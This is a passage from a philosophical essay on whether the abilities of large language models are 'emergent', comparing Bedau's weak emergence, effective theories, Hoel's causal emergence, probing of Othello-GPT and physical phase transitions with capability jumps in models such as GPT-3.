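Coarse-graining can also remove nearly everything of interest. The cellular automaton Rule 110 can perform any computation that an ordinary computer can, but it becomes predictable if we record only whether a certain five-cell pattern is present. Rule 110 can never produce that pattern, so we can always correctly predict that it will be absent after the first step, but this prediction tells us almost nothing about what the automaton is doing.

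Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that even if many systems in nature are irreducible, scientists need not give up looking for solvable theories and simply run computer models. The case for giving up assumes that scientists need infinite precision, but physicists usually want to know only a few large-scale facts, which may be easy to predict.

### From fixed weights to an answer

In a trained network, the small parts are the artificial neurons, and the microdynamic is the arithmetic that each layer of neurons uses, with fixed weights, to act on the next. The prompt and the random seed are external conditions. Suppose the macrostate is that the network answers 347 + 231 with 578. Anyone can derive this by running the network or by doing its arithmetic by hand.

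Bedau admits only exact and certain inferences from the small-scale facts as short cuts, so predicting a network's answer by adding the numbers doesn't qualify. This method replaces billions of operations with three small sums, but it relies on test scores to show that the network is good at addition, and that is a generalisation from experience. For a pocket calculator, an engineer can prove from the circuit diagram that the display will always show the right total, so the calculator's answers aren't weakly emergent relative to its circuits. No such proof exists for GPT-3, and none could take the same form, because GPT-3 gets about a fifth of three-digit sums wrong. A short cut to its answers would have to predict the mistakes too.

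Better knowledge of how the network works internally might eventually provide a shortcut. Baeumel and colleagues made a start by finding groups of neurons for separate digits, but their swaps worked only about half the time in one model, which is far from an exact derivation.

GPT-3 passes every token through its 96 layers once, so the work for a single token doesn't grow the way it does when someone follows the R-pentomino further into the future. Even if no short cut exists, that would not set three-digit addition apart, because the wrong answers of the small networks may be just as impossible to derive without running them. Bedau concedes that his definition covers a great deal, possibly including a knife's ability to slice bread, relative to the knife's molecules. He thinks most weak emergence is uninteresting and that scientists have to find the cases that matter.

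### From training to an ability

Training resembles Bedau's examples much more closely. The microstates are now the weights, and the microdynamic is the rule that adjusts them after each batch of text. In its simplest form the rule is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t, b_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ adjustments, $b_t$ for the next batch of text and $L$ for the loss on that batch. The gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the adjustment. The architecture (the plan of which neurons are connected and how) determines how the loss depends on the weights. The seed fixes the starting weights, and the batches come in from outside, like the outside influences in Bedau's definition. The macrostate is that the finished network gets most three-digit sums right.

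Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, and nobody knows how to compute the final weights without going through the steps in between. Training GPT-3 took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, nearly a trillion times as many as it takes to process one token. If there is no shortcut, the model's ability to add is weakly emergent relative to the data, the architecture and the random seed.

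Bedau discusses a system that also adapts over time. In a model by the physicist Norman Packard, simulated agents search a grid for resources and reproduce, with mutations, if they find enough. Bedau and a colleague gave each agent a gene for its own mutation rate. In typical runs, the rates fell and clustered between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. In one run, the two researchers scrambled all the genes that controlled the agents' behaviour. The mutation rates rose sharply while the population learned to find resources again, and later fell back.

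Bedau counts this behaviour as weakly emergent, although he had expected it. In earlier runs with fixed mutation rates, populations had done best near that range, and he reasoned that evolution would drive the rates towards it. So one can predict a weakly emergent result without deriving it.

### Scaling laws and trial runs

Extending a scaling law from small models to a larger one gives predictions of this kind. By Bedau's standard this isn't a short cut, because the constants in the law come from measurements and not from the training rule. He discusses a similar case in another variant of the Game of Life, where a cell is alive at the next step only if exactly two of its neighbours are alive now. Almost every starting pattern grows into a chaotic mass that spreads without end. A little experience is enough to predict this growth, but Bedau still calls it weakly emergent because people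 learned of it by watching.

A smaller trial run simulates a different system from the large model. To learn about the large model from it, developers have to assume that the two will behave alike, which they don't when a capability jump occurs.

Bedau's standard is therefore too strict to show what developers can know in advance. An ability could be weakly emergent and still be one that everybody saw coming. For practical purposes, a short cut only has to be accurate enough for the question. Let $s$ be the large model's actual score and $\hat{s}$ the forecast. The forecast is good enough if

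$$|\hat{s} - s| \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error that wouldn't change the answer. If the question was whether GPT-3 would get most three-digit sums right, a forecast of 60 percent would have been good enough, even though it was 20 points too low. To know which of the 2,000 sums it would get wrong, one would have needed something close to a full simulation.

Capability jumps make even the modest question harder to answer. Suppose a score rises from 10 to 70 percent when a model doubles in size, and a forecaster expects the rise at twice the correct size. The forecast for a model just past the real jump is then 60 points too low, although the forecast of its loss may be nearly perfect. How often forecasters make such errors is an empirical question that Bedau's definition doesn't help answer.

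People choose only the question and the acceptable error. Once they have, whether a sufficiently accurate short cut exists is a fact about the system, just as it is a fact about rule 146 that black stretches shrink at a steady rate. Allowing for error therefore does not make emergence a matter of taste.

### Havlík's argument

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* draws a much bolder conclusion from the lack of short cuts. Havlík begins with the artificial neuron, which is not mysterious but responds nonlinearly. Without this nonlinearity, any number of layers would be equivalent to one, and the network couldn't learn complicated patterns. He also connects nonlinearity with Summers and Dinneen's 2021 finding that training is extremely sensitive to a single starting weight. He compares this sensitivity to the butterfly effect that Edward Lorenz found in his weather models.

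He infers from this that there is no analytical route between neurons and abilities in either direction, or between the training data and the abilities. He cites Bedau's phrase "underivability except by simulation", but prefers the term "realisation", because an ability becomes known only when training produces it. He also notes that an ability such as recognising cats belongs to the whole network and not to any single neuron. He concludes that the abilities of language models are genuinely emergent, like phenomena in physics, chemistry and biology, and that people who argue about scale and scoring miss this.

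Neither nonlinearity nor sensitivity to small changes shows that a system's behaviour can be predicted only by simulation. Spreading Life is nonlinear, since eight living neighbours have the same effect on a dead cell as one, yet a simple formula gives the pattern's size. Sensitivity does make it hopeless to predict a network's individual weights from an imprecise starting point, but an ability is a macrostate, which many different sets of weights may produce. Networks that start from different random weights often reach similar scores, although they make different mistakes. So even if a tiny change to one weight alters the final weights as much as new starting values for all of them would, it may hardly affect the ability. Similarly, in the chaotic variant of the Game of Life, changing one cell alters the details everywhere but doesn't stop the mass of living cells from spreading.

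Our inability to work back from a model's abilities to its neurons is even weaker evidence of emergence. You can't tell what a customer bought from the total on a receipt, because many baskets cost the same. But the total isn't emergent, because anyone with the basket and the price list can calculate it.

Even if Havlík is right that no shortcut to the abilities exists, his conclusion doesn't follow from Bedau's account. Havlík describes emergent phenomena, in terms that recall Samuel Alexander, as a new order of existence with special laws of its own. Bedau holds that weakly emergent phenomena are nothing over and above the small-scale processes, both in what they are and in what they cause. On his view, only the explanation can't be reduced, because it has no simple form. Inferring a new order of existence from this requires a further premise, such as that whatever has no short derivation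 must be a separate thing. The shuffled pack of cards is a counterexample to that premise.

Havlík also argues that abilities are emergent because they belong to the whole and not to the parts. Bedau calls this nominal emergence and gives the example of a circle, which has a shape although its points have none. We can easily derive that a figure is a circle from its points all being equally far from the centre. The small GPT-3 models also have properties that no single neuron has, such as getting three-digit sums wrong. Havlík might accept this, since he thinks that abilities that improve smoothly are emergent too. But then his argument gives no reason to think that a capability jump marks the appearance of something smaller networks lack.

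Bedau's contrast between the glider gun and the heap suggests better evidence. A network that got 347 + 231 right only because it had memorised the answer would be like the heap. A network with a general procedure for adding would be like the gun, because it would also get 348 + 231 right and networks with quite different weights could contain the same procedure. The digit groups that Baeumel and colleagues found are some evidence of such a procedure, but they don't yet show that failing networks lack it. Researchers could look for the procedure in failing networks whether or not there is a short cut to the outcome of training.

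## Emergence as a new and simpler description

Many physicists and complexity scientists say a system shows emergence when a few large-scale variables predict its behaviour well without the details of its parts. They care less about whether anyone can derive the behaviour from those details than about whether predicting it requires them. An emergent property may therefore be easy to derive, and the novelty is in the large-scale variables and the laws that connect them.

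### Water without molecules

A glass of water contains about $8 \times 10^{24}$ molecules. A full classical list of their positions and velocities would need six numbers for each. An engineer who wants to know how the water will flow uses only its velocity $\mathbf{v}$ and pressure $p$ at each place. If the water isn't compressed, and leaving gravity aside, these obey

$$\rho\left(\frac{\partial \mathbf{v}}{\partial t} + (\mathbf{v}\cdot\nabla)\mathbf{v}\right) = -\nabla p + \mu\nabla^2\mathbf{v}$$

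where $\rho$ is the density of the water and $\mu$ its viscosity, or resistance to flow. The left side is mass times acceleration for a small volume of water, and the right side adds up the forces from pressure and friction. The molecules affect the result only through $\rho$ and $\mu$, which anyone can measure with scales and a narrow tube. Claude-Louis Navier and George Stokes worked out the equation in the first half of the nineteenth century, decades before physicists agreed that molecules exist.

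Fluid dynamics is an effective theory, a set of laws about coarse-grained variables that predicts well without reference to the details beneath. Write $X_t$ for the detailed state of the water at time $t$ and $Y_t$ for the summary. The summary screens off the details if

$$P(Y_{t+1} \mid Y_t, X_t) \approx P(Y_{t+1} \mid Y_t)$$

Someone who already knows the velocity and pressure everywhere in a fluid would hardly improve their forecast of its flow by learning where each molecule is. This has limits. In a channel a few molecules wide, for example, the positions of individual molecules matter, and the equation fails.

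### Five conditions

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell require at least this much of any claim of emergence: a coarse-graining of what one observes, together with a compressed description of the system that still predicts. They call this necessary but not sufficient. It is easy to see why, since a summary that records only "there is water in the glass" is very short and nearly always predicts correctly. They say the word typically applies when at least some of these five conditions hold:

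1. **Scaling.** Adding more components of a generic kind leads to a new internal organisation, which a new and economical description can capture.
2. **Criticality.** The system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and its new organisation lends itself to a new description.
3. **Compression.** The system contains compressed representations and uses them to represent things more accurately or efficiently.
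4. **Novel bases.** The system acquires a new set of basic elements, a kind of internal alphabet, in which it encodes regularities.
5. **Generalization.** An adaptive system can use what it acquired on one task to solve different tasks.

The list combines two distinct ideas. Scaling and criticality concern whether an observer can describe the system briefly, while compression concerns whether the system itself uses a summary. Water has a pressure, but its flow doesn't depend on a stored record of that pressure. A neural network might contain such a record, and finding one would be a more specific result than finding that the network's behaviour is easy to summarise.

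Only criticality involves sudden change, and Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell say explicitly that emergence doesn't require it. A new description can become available gradually, as it does for air. In a region that contains $N$ molecules on average, the actual number typically varies by about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the total. With 100 molecules, the density fluctuates by around 10 percent, so treating the air as a smooth fluid is of little use. With a trillion molecules, the fluctuation is about one part in a million. The smooth description improves steadily as the number of molecules grows, with no sudden jump.

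A jump in performance can also occur without emergence. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell give the example of a program that fails completely until someone adds a last control loop, and then works perfectly. So on this account, the shape of GPT-3's curve for three-digit addition isn't enough to show whether the model's ability to add is emergent.

They also claim that "different" in Anderson's title refers to new coarse-grained variables and rules. This fits much of the 1972 essay, including his insistence that each level needs its own laws and concepts, and his interest in the rigidity of crystals. But Anderson gave at least as much space to how hard it is to get from the basic laws to those concepts, and an effective theory doesn't have to be hard to reach. Poincaré's argument about the roulette wheel takes only a few lines to derive a simple higher-level law, that red and black come up about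 equally often. Their reading seems right about what Anderson thought was new, but it leaves out why he thought physicists would need so much creativity to find it.

Machines complicate the account. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell accept that every engineered system has to screen off microscopic details, since a calculator that went wrong whenever an atom moved would be useless. They point out that people rarely call such systems emergent, because someone designed them to behave that way. A quartz crystal, by contrast, produces a voltage under pressure although nobody chose its structure for that purpose. Here they bring in how a system came about, which is a separate matter from how briefly one can describe it. (They therefore distinguish physical systems from ones that take in knowledge from a complex environment, such as language models.)

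### Whether a new description refers to something new

The equation for water is a new description, but it is less clear that it describes a new thing, since the glass contains only molecules. The philosopher of physics De Haro (2019), in *Towards a Theory of Emergence for the Physical Sciences*, proposes a test for telling a new description from a new thing. He separates a theory's mathematics, which he calls the bare theory, from its interpretation, which connects the mathematics to things in the world.

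Let $T_b$ be the detailed bare theory and $T_t$ the less detailed one. A map called $\mathrm{link}$ takes $T_b$ to $T_t$, for example by taking a limit or dropping small terms. The interpretations $i_b$ and $i_t$ take each theory to its domain, $D_b$ or $D_t$, which is the set of things and relations that the theory is about. There are then two routes from the detailed mathematics to the world: interpret it directly, or simplify it first and interpret the result. If

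$$i_b = i_t \circ \mathrm{link}$$

both routes lead to the same things, and any emergence is epistemic. The same goes for cases where the simplified theory is about only some of the things in $D_b$. Emergence is ontological if

$$D_t \not\subseteq D_b$$

so that the simplified theory refers to something that isn't in the domain of the detailed one.

Coarse-graining alone fails this test. For example, a table listing only who is over six feet tall leaves out facts from a table of everybody's exact height and adds none. De Haro says that liquid water passes, because fluid dynamics refers to a continuous medium, while a theory of molecules refers only to collections of separate particles, however many there are. He compares this to the names "Morning star" and "Evening star", which both refer to Venus but have different meanings. The two theories likewise describe the same water as different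 kinds of object.

This kind of emergence is compatible with reduction, because the two concern different parts of a theory. Even if a physicist can deduce the mathematics of fluids from the mathematics of molecules, only the fluid theory is about a continuous medium. De Haro's position is therefore close to Butterfield's, except that he locates the novelty in what the theory refers to rather than in the behaviour.

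But real water isn't continuous. De Haro agrees that a theory often refers to an idealised system that differs from the one in the laboratory. By "ontology" he means what a theory says there is, which realists and empiricists can both work out before they argue about whether it exists. That makes his criterion usable in practice, but it also makes "ontological" much weaker than most readers will expect, because meeting the criterion doesn't show that a glass of water contains anything besides molecules.

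The verdict also depends on how one interprets the equation. An engineer could take $\mathbf{v}$ and $p$ to be averages over many molecules. Then fluid dynamics is a coarse-graining with nothing new in its domain, and the emergence of water is epistemic. De Haro says that one should first settle on the best interpretation by independent standards, and must not change it to get the answer one wants. This is sensible, but the averages seem at least as good an interpretation as the continuous medium.

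Wolpert and Krakauer (2026), in *The Logic of Emergence*, also start from the fact that sciences at different scales seem to need different mathematical languages. They use model theory, the branch of logic that studies how formal languages relate to the structures they describe, and apply it to cases such as genetics and chemistry or psychology and neurobiology. They show that the same set of scientific fields can be ordered in several different ways, so the sciences may not form a single hierarchy like Anderson's, with each at its own level. Under another relation, which allows cycles, the whole set may have to collapse into one field. These results are a reason to be careful with the phrase "the higher level", although they don't tell us whether the things on any level are new.

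### Fewer powers and the exclusion argument

Jessica Wilson thinks that a higher-level thing can be distinct because it has less than its base, and that this makes its emergence metaphysical and not merely descriptive. Her condition for weak emergence is that a higher-level feature $H$ has some, but not all, of the causal powers of the lower-level feature $L$ on which it depends at the time:

$$\varnothing \neq \mathrm{powers}(H) \subsetneq \mathrm{powers}(L)$$

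She connects this with degrees of freedom, the independent quantities needed to specify a system's state. Anderson's steel ruler, for example, has roughly $10^{23}$ atoms, each with three position coordinates. But because the atoms hold each other in place, describing where the ruler is takes only six numbers, three for its position and three for its orientation. The ruler also bends and vibrates a little, so six numbers are enough only for some purposes.

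Wilson's view is partly an answer to Jaegwon Kim, whose exclusion argument threatens all higher-level causes that aren't identical to lower-level ones. Suppose that a person's pain makes them pull their hand away from a stove. Let $H$ be the pain, $L$ the state of the brain that realises it, and $E$ the movement of the hand. Kim then argues roughly as follows:

1. $H$ depends on $L$ but isn't identical to it.
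2. $E$ is a physical event, so it has a sufficient physical cause, which is $L$.
3. An event doesn't normally have two separate sufficient causes, as a death does when two bullets hit the heart at once.
4. Therefore $L$ causes $E$, and $H$ doesn't.

The argument doesn't depend on anything specific to pain. If it works for every higher-level property, only the smallest parts seem to have causal power, and pressure never bursts a pipe. Many philosophers take this as a sign that a premise must be wrong. Kim replied that the argument doesn't apply to some large-scale properties. A table's weight, for instance, consists in its having parts with certain weights, and the table can crush a foot although none of its atoms can. He meant the argument to apply to properties such as pain that many different physical states could realise.

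One reply is to deny that $H$ and $L$ are separate in the relevant way. When a penknife's blade cuts a piece of tape, the penknife cuts it too, but there is only one cut. Similarly, if the powers of $H$ are among the powers of $L$, as Wilson holds, the hand's movement doesn't have two independent causes in the way that a death from two bullets does. A critic can still say that $H$ contributes nothing beyond what $L$ contributes, and Wilson has to maintain that having a distinct set of powers is enough to make $H$ a distinct cause.

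Another reply is that $L$ includes too much to be the best candidate for the cause. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20°C. One could in principle predict the reading from the exact state of every particle in the room, but that state wasn't necessary, because countless other arrangements would have produced the same reading. The temperature was necessary, because a different temperature would have given a different reading. This is a good account of which variable to cite in an explanation. But Kim could accept it and still insist that the particles alone produced the reading, so the dispute depends on whether causing something means producing it or making a difference to it.

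### A calculation with four states

Hoel also tries to measure how much a summary adds. The method is simplest to see in an example from Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*. A system has four possible states. From states 1, 2 and 3 it moves at random to one of those three, each with probability $\tfrac13$. From state 4 it always stays in state 4. Row $i$ of this table gives the probabilities of the next state when the system starts in state $i$:

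$$\begin{bmatrix} \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & 0 \\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & 0 \\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

Effective information measures how much setting the system's state tells an experimenter, on average, about what it will do next. The experimenter sets each of the $n$ states equally often, and

$$EI = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_{ij}\log_2\frac{p_{ij}}{q_j}$$

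where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of going from state $i$ to state $j$, and $q_j$ is the overall probability of ending in state $j$. (Terms with $p_{ij}=0$ count as zero.) Here every $q_j$ is $\tfrac14$. Setting the system to state 1 raises the probability of states 1, 2 and 3 from $\tfrac14$ to $\tfrac13$, which is worth $\log_2\tfrac43 \approx 0.415$ bits. States 2 and 3 are worth the same. Setting it to state 4 raises the probability of state 4 from $\tfrac14$ to 1, which is worth $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. So

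$$EI_{\text{detailed}} = \frac{3(0.415) + 2}{4} \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

Now group states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state $A$ and call state 4 $B$. $A$ always leads to $A$ and $B$ to $B$. If the experimenter sets $A$ and $B$ equally often, each setting raises the probability of its outcome from $\tfrac12$ to 1, and

$$EI_{\text{summary}} = \frac{1 + 1}{2} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

The summary scores higher than the full description, a result Hoel calls causal emergence. He compares it to sending messages over a noisy line. If a sender uses states 1, 2 and 3 as three different signals, there will be many errors because the system scrambles them. Treating the three states as one signal leaves fewer signals to send, but each arrives intact. The effect can also occur without randomness. In another of Hoel's examples, six logic gates with completely predictable behaviour score 2.43 bits when described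 in detail and 3 bits when summarised, because many of the detailed states lead to the same result.

The 0.19 bits in the four-state example come from a change in what the experimenter does. Setting the four states equally often puts the system in $A$ three quarters of the time, while setting $A$ and $B$ equally often puts it there half the time. Let $a$ be the probability that the experimenter starts the system in $A$, and let states 1, 2 and 3 share that probability equally. Both descriptions then give exactly the same amount of information:

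$$-a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

This is 0.81 bits with $a = \tfrac34$ and 1 bit with $a = \tfrac12$, so the detailed description scores as high as the simpler one when the experimenter uses state 4 half the time.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, made this objection with an eight-state example. He calls the result a normalisation issue. Anyone who knows the detailed state can work out the summary, so the details must predict the future at least as well as the summary does, as long as the comparison uses matching probabilities. *Causal Emergence* (2022) likewise objects that the uniform distribution is extraneous to the system, and adds that an instruction such as "set the system to $A$" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify which of the three states to use.

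Hoel answers that nature itself might disturb a system in a pattern that suits the summary. In the later paper, Hoel defends treating the states at each scale equally by noting that someone who measures how well a switch controls a lamp doesn't weight "on" and "off" by the atoms involved. Both points justify using the summary as a model, but they don't show that it contains causal information missing from the details, since a different choice of experiments removes the gap between the two.

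Other measures are less sensitive to that choice. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) found that summaries score higher on many of them, and that overall effective information was the only one to show no gain when calculated with the probabilities of states actually occurring. Hoel has since replaced effective information with measures of how reliably causes lead to effects and how specific those effects are. One version divides the information by the most that a system with that number of states could carry. When $a=\tfrac12$, the detailed description of the four-state system carries 1 bit out of a possible 2, for a score of 0.5, and the summary carries 1 bit out of a possible 1, for a score of 1. The gain therefore survives Aaronson's objection, but the summary scores higher because it leaves out distinctions that don't affect what happens next, not because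 it carries more information.

This seems to be a real fact about the system. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, argues that Hoel's result supports only epistemic emergence, because only the description has changed, and every intervention on $A$ is also an intervention on one of the detailed states. But he doesn't think the summary is arbitrary. He uses Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern, which James Ladyman and Don Ross developed. Roughly, a pattern is real if it supports predictions and encodes part of the system more efficiently than a complete list of details would. Whether a pattern does this is an objective question, so on this view states 1, 2 and 3 belong together whether or not anyone has noticed, though grouping them gives them no new power.

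Applying any such measure to a language model would be hard. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) says that effective information requires knowing both the detailed dynamics and the right coarse-graining. Developers know the arithmetic of a network exactly, but they don't know which groupings of its activity matter, and they can't try them all, since even eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways. The result may also depend on the measure chosen. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) notes that the measures aren't equivalent and can rank the same system differently.

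### A network that plays Othello

Researchers have had more success by guessing what the summary might be and looking for it inside a network. The best-known case involves Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then become the player's. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current board, which a list of earlier moves doesn't show directly.

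As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to predict legal moves in Othello from sequences of earlier ones. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board. The network, known as Othello-GPT, has 25 million parameters, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that over 99 percent of its moves are legal. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts two possible explanations. The network might rely on surface statistics, such as which moves tend to follow which, or it might keep track of the board.

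Li and colleagues trained probes, small programs that predict the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. The probes recovered the full board, but that alone is weak evidence, because they were complex enough that they might have computed the board themselves from traces of the earlier moves. Later work by Neel Nanda and colleagues largely removed this worry. They found that a much simpler linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activity, also works if it classifies squares as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, because the network represents the squares relative to whose turn it is.

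Li and colleagues also edited the internal board. If the network only happened to carry a record of the board without using it, changing the record should make no difference. But after the edit the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board and not on the real one. *MetaOthello* (2026), which repeats the experiment on networks trained on variants of the game, describes the simplest way to do it:

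$$h \rightarrow h + \gamma\, w$$

Here $h$ is the activity at some layer, $w$ is the direction the probe associates with, say, "this square is mine", and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the push.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell treat Othello-GPT as a possible example of emergence through compression. One of their two reservations is that they see only weak evidence that the network's internal representation of the board causes its predictions. That seems too harsh, since predictable changes to the representation produce predictable changes in the moves. The choice of how many layers to edit does complicate the experiments, though. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) notes that editing a single layer has some effect but editing several works better, and suggests that the network builds the representation gradually while using it. *MetaOthello* edits every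 layer and acknowledges that this may be a stronger intervention than necessary.

Their other reservation is that the network may contain a large "bag of heuristics" instead of a compact model of the game. One heuristic might be that if I have just played on A4, B4 is yours and C4 is mine, then B4 becomes mine. A person who knows the rules needs only one principle for the whole board, but a network might have separate versions for different squares and directions, with exceptions where they clash.

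This is a serious objection to calling the mechanism compact, but a weaker one to the claim that the network has an internal board. It concerns how the network computes what is on each square. Even if that takes hundreds of local rules, the result may still be 64 variables with three possible values each (mine, yours or empty), and the choice of move may still depend on those variables. Similarly, a bank can calculate balances with a tangled program, and the balance still determines whether a payment goes through. The local rules would show up mainly as mistakes, in positions where they disagree.

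The screening-off condition suggests a test that doesn't depend on how the network computes the board. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position with the same player to move. If the internal board screens off the earlier moves, the network should predict the same legal moves after each order. If its predictions differ, they depend on details of the game's history that the board leaves out, and the short description is only an approximation.

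Othello-GPT also illustrates how little the account has to do with capability jumps. Li and colleagues found a representation of the board in one network and did not compare networks of different sizes. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reports that later work found such a representation even in a single-layer network, and that it gets stronger with more layers. The smooth description of air similarly improves with the number of molecules.

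Whether the board is something new in the network depends on the criterion used, but the experimental findings hold either way. Each of the board's variables is a function of the network's activity, so by De Haro's test the board is a coarse-graining and the emergence is epistemic. Wilson could argue that the board is distinct because it has only some of the powers of that activity, namely the power to influence which moves count as legal.

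### Short descriptions of addition

"It answers with the true sum" is a very short description of a model that adds. This description predicts most of the largest GPT-3 model's answers to three-digit sums and hardly any of the smaller models' answers. A capability jump is therefore always a jump in how well one particular short description fits. But we already knew that from the score, and Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell want variables inside the network, at a level above individual weights, that explain the answers.

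The groups of neurons that Baeumel and colleagues found are candidates. Write the two numbers with units digits $a_0$ and $b_0$. An effective theory of a network that adds without carrying would contain a variable

$$u = a_0 + b_0$$

with similar variables for the tens and hundreds, and would say that the answer consists of these three digits in order. Swapping the activity of the units group should then change the last digit and nothing else. In one model the swaps did this only about half the time, which leaves much of the behaviour to details that the three variables omit.

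Such a theory could also describe an unsuccessful network. Suppose a network added each column correctly but never carried, so that it answered 347 + 285 with 522. Its behaviour would follow from three variables and one rule, with no exceptions. Two random digits add up to 9 or less 55 percent of the time, so it would get about $0.55^3$, or 17 percent, of three-digit sums right. By the standard of a new and simpler description, this network would be a better example of emergence than one that scored 80 percent by a method nobody could summarise.

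## Whether the comparison with physics holds for language models

Anderson's title became a slogan in machine learning partly through Steinhardt's essay *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, posted in January 2022. Wei and colleagues adapted its definition of emergence several months later. Steinhardt (2022) uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase, and "phase transition" only for sharp changes. A little uranium does nothing special, but enough of it packed closely together starts a nuclear reaction, which is a sharp change. Emergence can also be gradual, as when a growing population lets more people give up farming for other trades.

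Steinhardt gives four examples from machine learning. Cheaper storage made it practical to learn from data (a gigabyte cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990), and faster computers later made deep neural networks practical. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. In grokking, a network suddenly starts to get new examples right long after it has memorised its training examples. Steinhardt concludes that extrapolating trends is partly self-defeating, because one trend is that trends break more and more often, and that future systems will fail in strange ways that current ones don't.

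Four cases are little evidence that the rate is rising, and Steinhardt admits that the list probably suffers from selection bias. The first two cases also concern what was practical for researchers to do. Only the last two resemble Anderson's crystals, because they describe changes in how trained networks behave.

Later writers relied more heavily on the comparison with physics. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* explains capability jumps by analogy with phase transitions, and the review *Emergence* credits Wei and colleagues with making the idea "concrete and rigorous". But Wei and colleagues define a phase transition as a dramatic change that nobody would have foreseen by examining smaller systems. By that definition, boiling would not be a phase transition if someone could predict it that way. Physicists' definition doesn't depend on surprise, and it has several requirements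 that a steep curve alone can't meet.

### A magnet and a language model

Iron loses its magnetism when its temperature rises past about 770°C. The table compares this transition with a capability jump.

| Ingredient | In iron | Nearest counterpart in a language model | Has anyone identified it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantity | Temperature | Parameters, data or computation | Partly, but the threshold varies between model families |
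| Order parameter | Magnetisation | Some measure of internal organisation | Not for three-digit addition |
| Infinite-size limit | More and more atoms at a given temperature | Unclear, since size is already the controlling quantity | Only in simplified models |
| Broken symmetry | Between opposite directions of magnetisation | Perhaps between interchangeable neurons | No |
| What stays fixed as size grows | The kind of atom and the forces between atoms | The training text and the general design | Only roughly |

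A physicist can warm a piece of iron by a degree without changing anything else. *Large Language Models and Emergence* objects that "scale" is plotted as a single quantity but stands for billions of interdependent parameters, a huge body of text, or both. Wei and colleagues themselves suggest treating emergence as a function of many correlated variables. Two of the models they discuss, Gopher and Chinchilla, took about the same computation to train and both beat chance on a broad exam, but Gopher has 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla has 70 billion.

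The comparison with physics allows for thresholds that move. Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and physicists can calculate how much lower from the air pressure. Nobody has a comparable formula for the thresholds at which language models gain abilities. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) treats language models as a system from statistical physics and reports a critical size of about 7 billion parameters, above which models have capabilities that smaller ones lack. This is hard to reconcile with Wei and colleagues' list, where thresholds range from 40 million parameters (for eight-digit addition with written-out steps) to 540 billion.

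An order parameter is a number that is near zero in one phase and large in the other. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) says that an order parameter is most convincing when it isn't the score being explained. If only the test score changes, the jump may come from the test. For three-digit addition, the success rate of the digit swaps by Baeumel and colleagues would be one candidate, if someone also measured it in networks that can't add. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) propose the coherence of words as an order parameter, but they trained a network of only one size, so they couldn't check whether the change gets sharper as networks grow.

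That check is essential because of the infinite-size limit. In a magnet, temperature and size are separate. Physicists vary the temperature at one size, repeat this at larger sizes, and see whether the change narrows around the same temperature. Near the critical value $\lambda_c$ of the controlling quantity $\lambda$, they expect an order parameter to behave, apart from an overall factor that may depend on size, like

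$$A_s(\lambda) \approx F\big((\lambda - \lambda_c)\,s^{1/\nu}\big)$$

where $s$ is the size, $F$ is one curve for all sizes and $\nu$ is a constant. The width of the transition then shrinks as $s^{-1/\nu}$. If $\nu = 1$, a system ten times as large has a transition one tenth as wide. The usual graph of a capability jump has size on the horizontal axis, so size plays the part of temperature and nothing is left to take to infinity. This seems to me a more basic difficulty than the number of variables hidden in "scale". To get round it, researchers need a second quantity to vary, such as the amount of training data, and then have to compare the resulting curves across sizes.

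A phase transition need not break a symmetry, although broken symmetry is central to Anderson's essay. Boiling water, for example, breaks none. Neural networks do have a symmetry, since exchanging two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the output unchanged. But random starting weights already make the neurons different, whether or not the network can add, so this symmetry doesn't break when that ability appears. If no symmetry breaks at a capability jump, the jump can still be called a phase transition, but Anderson's explanation of why large things have new properties such as rigidity doesn't apply to it.

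Finally, an atom added to a piece of iron is like the atoms already there, but a larger language model isn't a smaller one with extra pieces attached. The smallest GPT-3 model has 12 layers and the largest has 96, and training gave every parameter in each model its own value.

### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell base their main objection on this difference. They call a system "knowledge-out" if its complicated behaviour comes from many simple, nearly identical parts that follow simple rules, as in a gas or a crystal. A "knowledge-in" system, such as an organism, an economy or a language model, takes in a lot of structured information from its surroundings through a process that adjusts its parts individually.

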